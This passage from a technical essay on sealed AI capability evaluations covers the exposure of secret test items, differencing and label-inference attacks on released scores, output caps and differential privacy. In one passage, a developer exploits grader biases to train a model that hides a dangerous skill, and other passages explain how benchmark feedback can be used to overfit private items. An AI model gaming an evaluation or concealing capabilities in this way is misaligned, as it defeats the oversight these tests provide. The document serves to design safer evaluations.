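Strictly speaking, the seal has failed as soon as one outsider reads a secret item. That person cannot be made to forget the question, and if the test concerns biological weapons, a correct response may itself be dangerous. For some items, this may be reason enough to allow no human review.

For most items, though, the extra exposure is limited. The evaluator's staff wrote the questions and keys, so some people already know them. The responses are new, but a sample of failed items contains mostly wrong ones. Even if 20 of the 420 fails were grading errors, the reviewer would see only about three fully correct answers among the 58. Mixing in canaries instead of genuine passed items keeps that number low. Wrong answers can still contain dangerous fragments, so the reviewer should be someone who can be trusted with correct ones.

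Such people exist in many fields. A specialist who works with dangerous pathogens under government clearance, for example, may learn little from a model's answer. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) explains that American and British experts could study warhead verification in depth because a 1958 agreement already allowed them to exchange classified information about nuclear weapons. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, had no such agreement, yet the joint exercises convinced both governments that foreign inspectors could enter sensitive facilities without compromising national security.

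The evaluator can keep its most dangerous items out of the draw, but the check then doesn't cover them. If the evaluator withheld 100 of the 420 failed items, all 20 false fails could be among those, and the reviewer would find none even by reading the other 320. A model could review the withheld items inside the enclave. The parties should report the model's count of false fails separately, because it is reliable only if the model doesn't share the grader's mistakes.

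## How much the checks themselves give away

If the enclave releases its verdict on a single question, the evaluator learns whether the model can answer it, which the developer may want to keep private. The developer learns little from one verdict on a question it has never seen, but it could use a breakdown by topic to find out what the test covers and train its next model for it.

| Check | What comes out | What it discloses about secret items |
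|---|---|---|
| Prewritten canaries | Verdicts on planted items | Nothing |
| Canaries drawn from the real pool | 149 transcripts, keys and verdicts | Those 149 items to both sides, nothing about the other 1,000 |
| Public calibration set | Verdicts on public transcripts | Nothing, unless the questions come from the secret pool |
| Agreement table | Four counts | Totals over all 1,000 items, to both sides |
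| Spot check | A count of errors | 58 whole items to the reviewer, one small number to both sides |

Canaries and public sets reveal how the grader behaves. If a developer learned that the grader marks a quarter of long correct answers wrong, it could train its model to write long answers and so hide a dangerous skill. Freezing the model's weights first prevents this in the current run, but the developer could still use the knowledge in the next one.

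### One verdict from two totals

Two total scores can together reveal the verdict on a single item, even if neither does alone. Suppose the enclave releases a score of 580 out of 1,000. The evaluator then finds a mistake in one answer key, withdraws the item and asks for a new total. If the new score is 579 out of 999, the grader had passed that item. If it is 580 out of 999, the grader had failed it.

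This is a differencing attack, though it can happen without ill intent. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that sees how many of its staff are receiving prenatal care and notices that the number rose on the day a particular person joined.

An agreement table reveals even more this way. If withdrawing the item changes the number of items that only the developer's grader passed from 20 to 19, the evaluator learns both graders' verdicts on it. The attack is reliable only if the other 999 verdicts stay the same. Running the model and the grader again could change some of them by chance, but the parties can't rely on that for protection.

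The developer can use the same method by changing the model instead of the items. It could submit one version, then another trained to refuse every question about a certain laboratory technique. If the score falls from 580 to 545 and nothing else has changed, the test contains at least 35 questions about that technique.

### Small groups

A breakdown by topic or difficulty can reveal verdicts on individual items, even without a second total to compare. If a topic has only one item, its score is that item's verdict. Larger groups can reveal verdicts too, since a score of 0 out of 30 means that all 30 answers were marked wrong.

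Statistics offices face the same problem with tables about people, and many refuse to publish counts for groups below a minimum size. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, reports that secure data facilities in the UK public sector use minimums from 3 to 30. Only 3 has an objective basis, because in a group of two, each member can subtract their own entry to learn the other's, while in a group of three, two members would have to cooperate to learn the third's. Ten is popular largely because other organisations use it. In a sealed evaluation, the minimum should count only items whose verdicts are still secret, since anyone who knows the other verdicts in a group can work out the last one.

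A minimum size does not stop differencing. One of Ritchie's tables shows 12 rural residents aged 50 to 54, and another shows that 11 of them own their homes. Both counts are above ten, but subtracting one from the other singles out the one resident who does not own their home.

Hiding small counts can create a new problem, because someone may be able to work out the missing counts by subtraction. Another of his tables omits counts below five, so it leaves out the graduates aged 60 to 64 and gives a total of 36 for that age group. The table of residents gives 40, so the missing count is 4. The parties would do better to merge small topics into larger ones than to leave gaps.

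### Recovering hidden labels from scores

Repeated scores can reveal an entire answer key. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) shows this in a competition to classify cervical scans into three categories. Contestants could submit predictions up to five times a day and see their score on 512 test images. Whitehill recovered all 512 hidden labels in fewer than 100 submissions and ranked fourth out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard without training a model.

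The score was log-loss, which depends on the probability that a contestant gives to each correct label. Whitehill tested up to six images at a time. For every image he had not yet tested, he gave all the categories equal probability, so he knew what those images added to the score. When he tested six, he chose probabilities that would give each of the 729 possible label combinations a different score. The organisers based the final ranking on a larger test set, and he fell to 225th.

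A single score can reveal every label if it is precise enough. Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, assign a different prime number to each item and choose the predictions so that the score reveals the product of the primes for items labelled 1. With five items and the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, a product of 165 can only be 3 × 5 × 11, so the second, third and fifth items are labelled 1. Their attacks also work when the organiser adds noise of limited size, because the attacker can make each label's effect on log-loss larger than the noise.

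A sealed evaluation is harder to attack because the developer cannot see the questions or submit a separate prediction for each, and one verdict changes a count of correct answers by only one. But an evaluator that could choose which items to count could work out individual verdicts from the totals, just as counterfeit coins can be found by weighing groups of them. Martinsson and Su (2020), in *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries*, cite a result by Erdős and Rényi that about 2n/log₂n random weighings will almost certainly identify every counterfeit among n coins. For 1,000 verdicts, that is roughly 200 totals, each covering about 500 items, so a minimum group size would not block any of them.

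Repeated evaluations can also leak information even when nobody is trying to recover verdicts. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that four competitions between 2020 and 2024 disclosed 10,000 scores on the same 100 private reasoning puzzles. Each score reveals little, but contestants can keep the changes that raise their score and gradually fit their systems to those puzzles.

Reporting a score for each task gives away more than reporting a single overall score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, simulated an attacker on four collections of language-model tests. The attacker submitted systems that chose at random between two models for each prompt, then used the leaderboard's feedback to combine them into a final entry. With feedback on each task, the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. With only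 an overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. The attack took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a sealed evaluation would allow, and it did not recover individual answers.

### Fixing the releases in advance

The simplest defence is to agree before the run on exactly which figures the enclave will release, who will receive them and how many times the evaluation may run. Ritchie explains that nobody can prove a table safe from differencing without knowing every other table that will ever be produced from the same data. Statistics offices therefore plan their official tables in advance and check them together. A sealed evaluation can be stricter, because attestation can show that the program releases only the agreed figures.

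The list should say what happens if an item turns out to be faulty. The parties could leave the total unchanged and treat the item's verdict as unknown, so that 580 out of 1,000 becomes "579 or 580 out of 999". This makes the score uncertain by one item but reveals nothing. The list should also include later evaluations that use the same items.

A cap on output limits how much a dishonest program can leak. A whole number from 0 to 1,000 carries at most 10 bits, a yes-or-no result carries one, and the four counts in an agreement table carry fewer than 28. A percentage with ten decimal places could carry about 40 bits, and hidden code could use the spare digits to encode the verdicts on chosen items. The allow-list for hidden code would not catch this, so a short piece of open code should reject anything except a whole number in the agreed range. The cap does not control what the remaining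 bits reveal, so hidden code could still use 10 bits to give the verdicts on ten particular items.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single item. The enclave adds random noise to each figure before releasing it, so changing one verdict makes little difference to the result. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, Near and Darais (2023) write that, for data about people, differential privacy means the outcome will be about the same whether or not you contribute your data.

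In a sealed evaluation, let x and x′ be any two sets of verdicts that differ on one item, and let M be the method that produces the released figure. M is ε-differentially private if, for every possible figure y,

P[M(x) = y] ≤ exp(ε) × P[M(x′) = y].

A smaller ε, the privacy parameter, gives stronger protection. When ε is 0.5, a result can be at most exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times as likely if the grader passed an item as if the grader failed it. Someone who thought a pass and a fail equally likely could become at most 62% sure of the verdict, even if they knew the other 999 verdicts.

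The usual way to hide an exact count is to add Laplace noise, whose probability falls exponentially with distance from zero. Its standard deviation is √2 ÷ ε, or about 2.8 items when ε is 0.5, and it stays within 6 items of zero 95% of the time. This is small against the 20-item margin in the running example, but it makes a breach easier to hide. A released score of 580 could come from an exact score of 586, where 14 false fails would be enough to hide a breach. To have a 95% chance of catching one of them, the reviewer would have to open 79 failed items instead of 58. The two sides also could not check that the committed verdicts add up to the released score.

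The cost grows with every further figure. If k figures share a total ε of 0.5, each needs k times as much noise.

| Figures released | Standard deviation of each | 95% range of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 items | ±6 |
| 2 | 5.7 items | ±12 |
| 4 | 11.3 items | ±24 |
| 7 | 19.8 items | ±42 |

The parties could keep the noise at 2.8 items per figure and accept weaker protection. With seven figures, the ε values would add up to 3.5, and someone who started at even odds could become 97% sure of a verdict. Steinke shows that this sum cannot be improved in the worst case, when one item affects every figure. Looser definitions of privacy, which ignore very unlikely results, need less noise when there are many figures.

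Groups that do not overlap need less noise, because each verdict affects only one group's count. The enclave could release the number of passes for each of ten topics with a standard deviation of 2.8 items per topic. But on a topic with 20 items, noise of 6 items in either direction would shift the pass rate by 30 percentage points, and adding a second breakdown by difficulty would double the noise in both breakdowns.

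Noise hides the count only if nobody can remove it. If the enclave released the same count 100 times with fresh noise, the average would be accurate to about 0.3 items, so it should add noise once and reuse the result. Each side can send the enclave a secret random number to generate the noise. Unlike the numbers that select items for a spot check, these must never become public, because anyone who had both sides' numbers could subtract the noise.

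Differential privacy is most useful when many models will take the same test. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) proposes releasing only whether each product passes a threshold, with some randomness in the comparison. The number of products that a set of tests can check then grows roughly with the square of the number of tests. For a single run with a short fixed list, an exact total over 1,000 items reveals very little, and the parties may reasonably decide they don't need noise.

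### Choosing what to release

The breakdowns that would best show whether a calibration set matches the secret items also reveal the most. To compare the two sets properly, the parties would want to know how many secret items there are for each combination of length, topic and difficulty, and how often the grader passed each kind. Four lengths, six topics and three levels of difficulty make 72 groups, with an average of 14 items each. These counts and pass rates would give the developer a detailed plan of the test and the evaluator a detailed profile of the model. Adding enough noise to hide single verdicts would make most of the groups useless for comparison.

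The enclave can make the comparison itself. Along with the corrected total, it could report the share of secret transcripts whose type has enough public examples to measure the grader's error rates. If that share were 91%, both sides would learn that the correction has no direct support for the other 9%, and the enclave would not have to name the topics involved.

Results on prewritten canaries and public transcripts should come first, because they reveal no secret items. Among figures about the secret items, the reviewer's count of confirmed errors offers the most assurance for the amount of information it reveals. The count is a number from 0 to 58, which carries fewer than 6 bits, and it comes from a random sample of the items in question. The main disclosure is to the reviewer, who reads the sample.

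If no person may read the items, the best substitute is to count how often each grader marked an answer correct that the other marked wrong. These two counts cover the whole test but miss any mistakes the graders share. Parties that already have the full table would learn nothing more from kappa. Scores by topic should stay inside the enclave unless the parties have a specific question that only those scores can answer.
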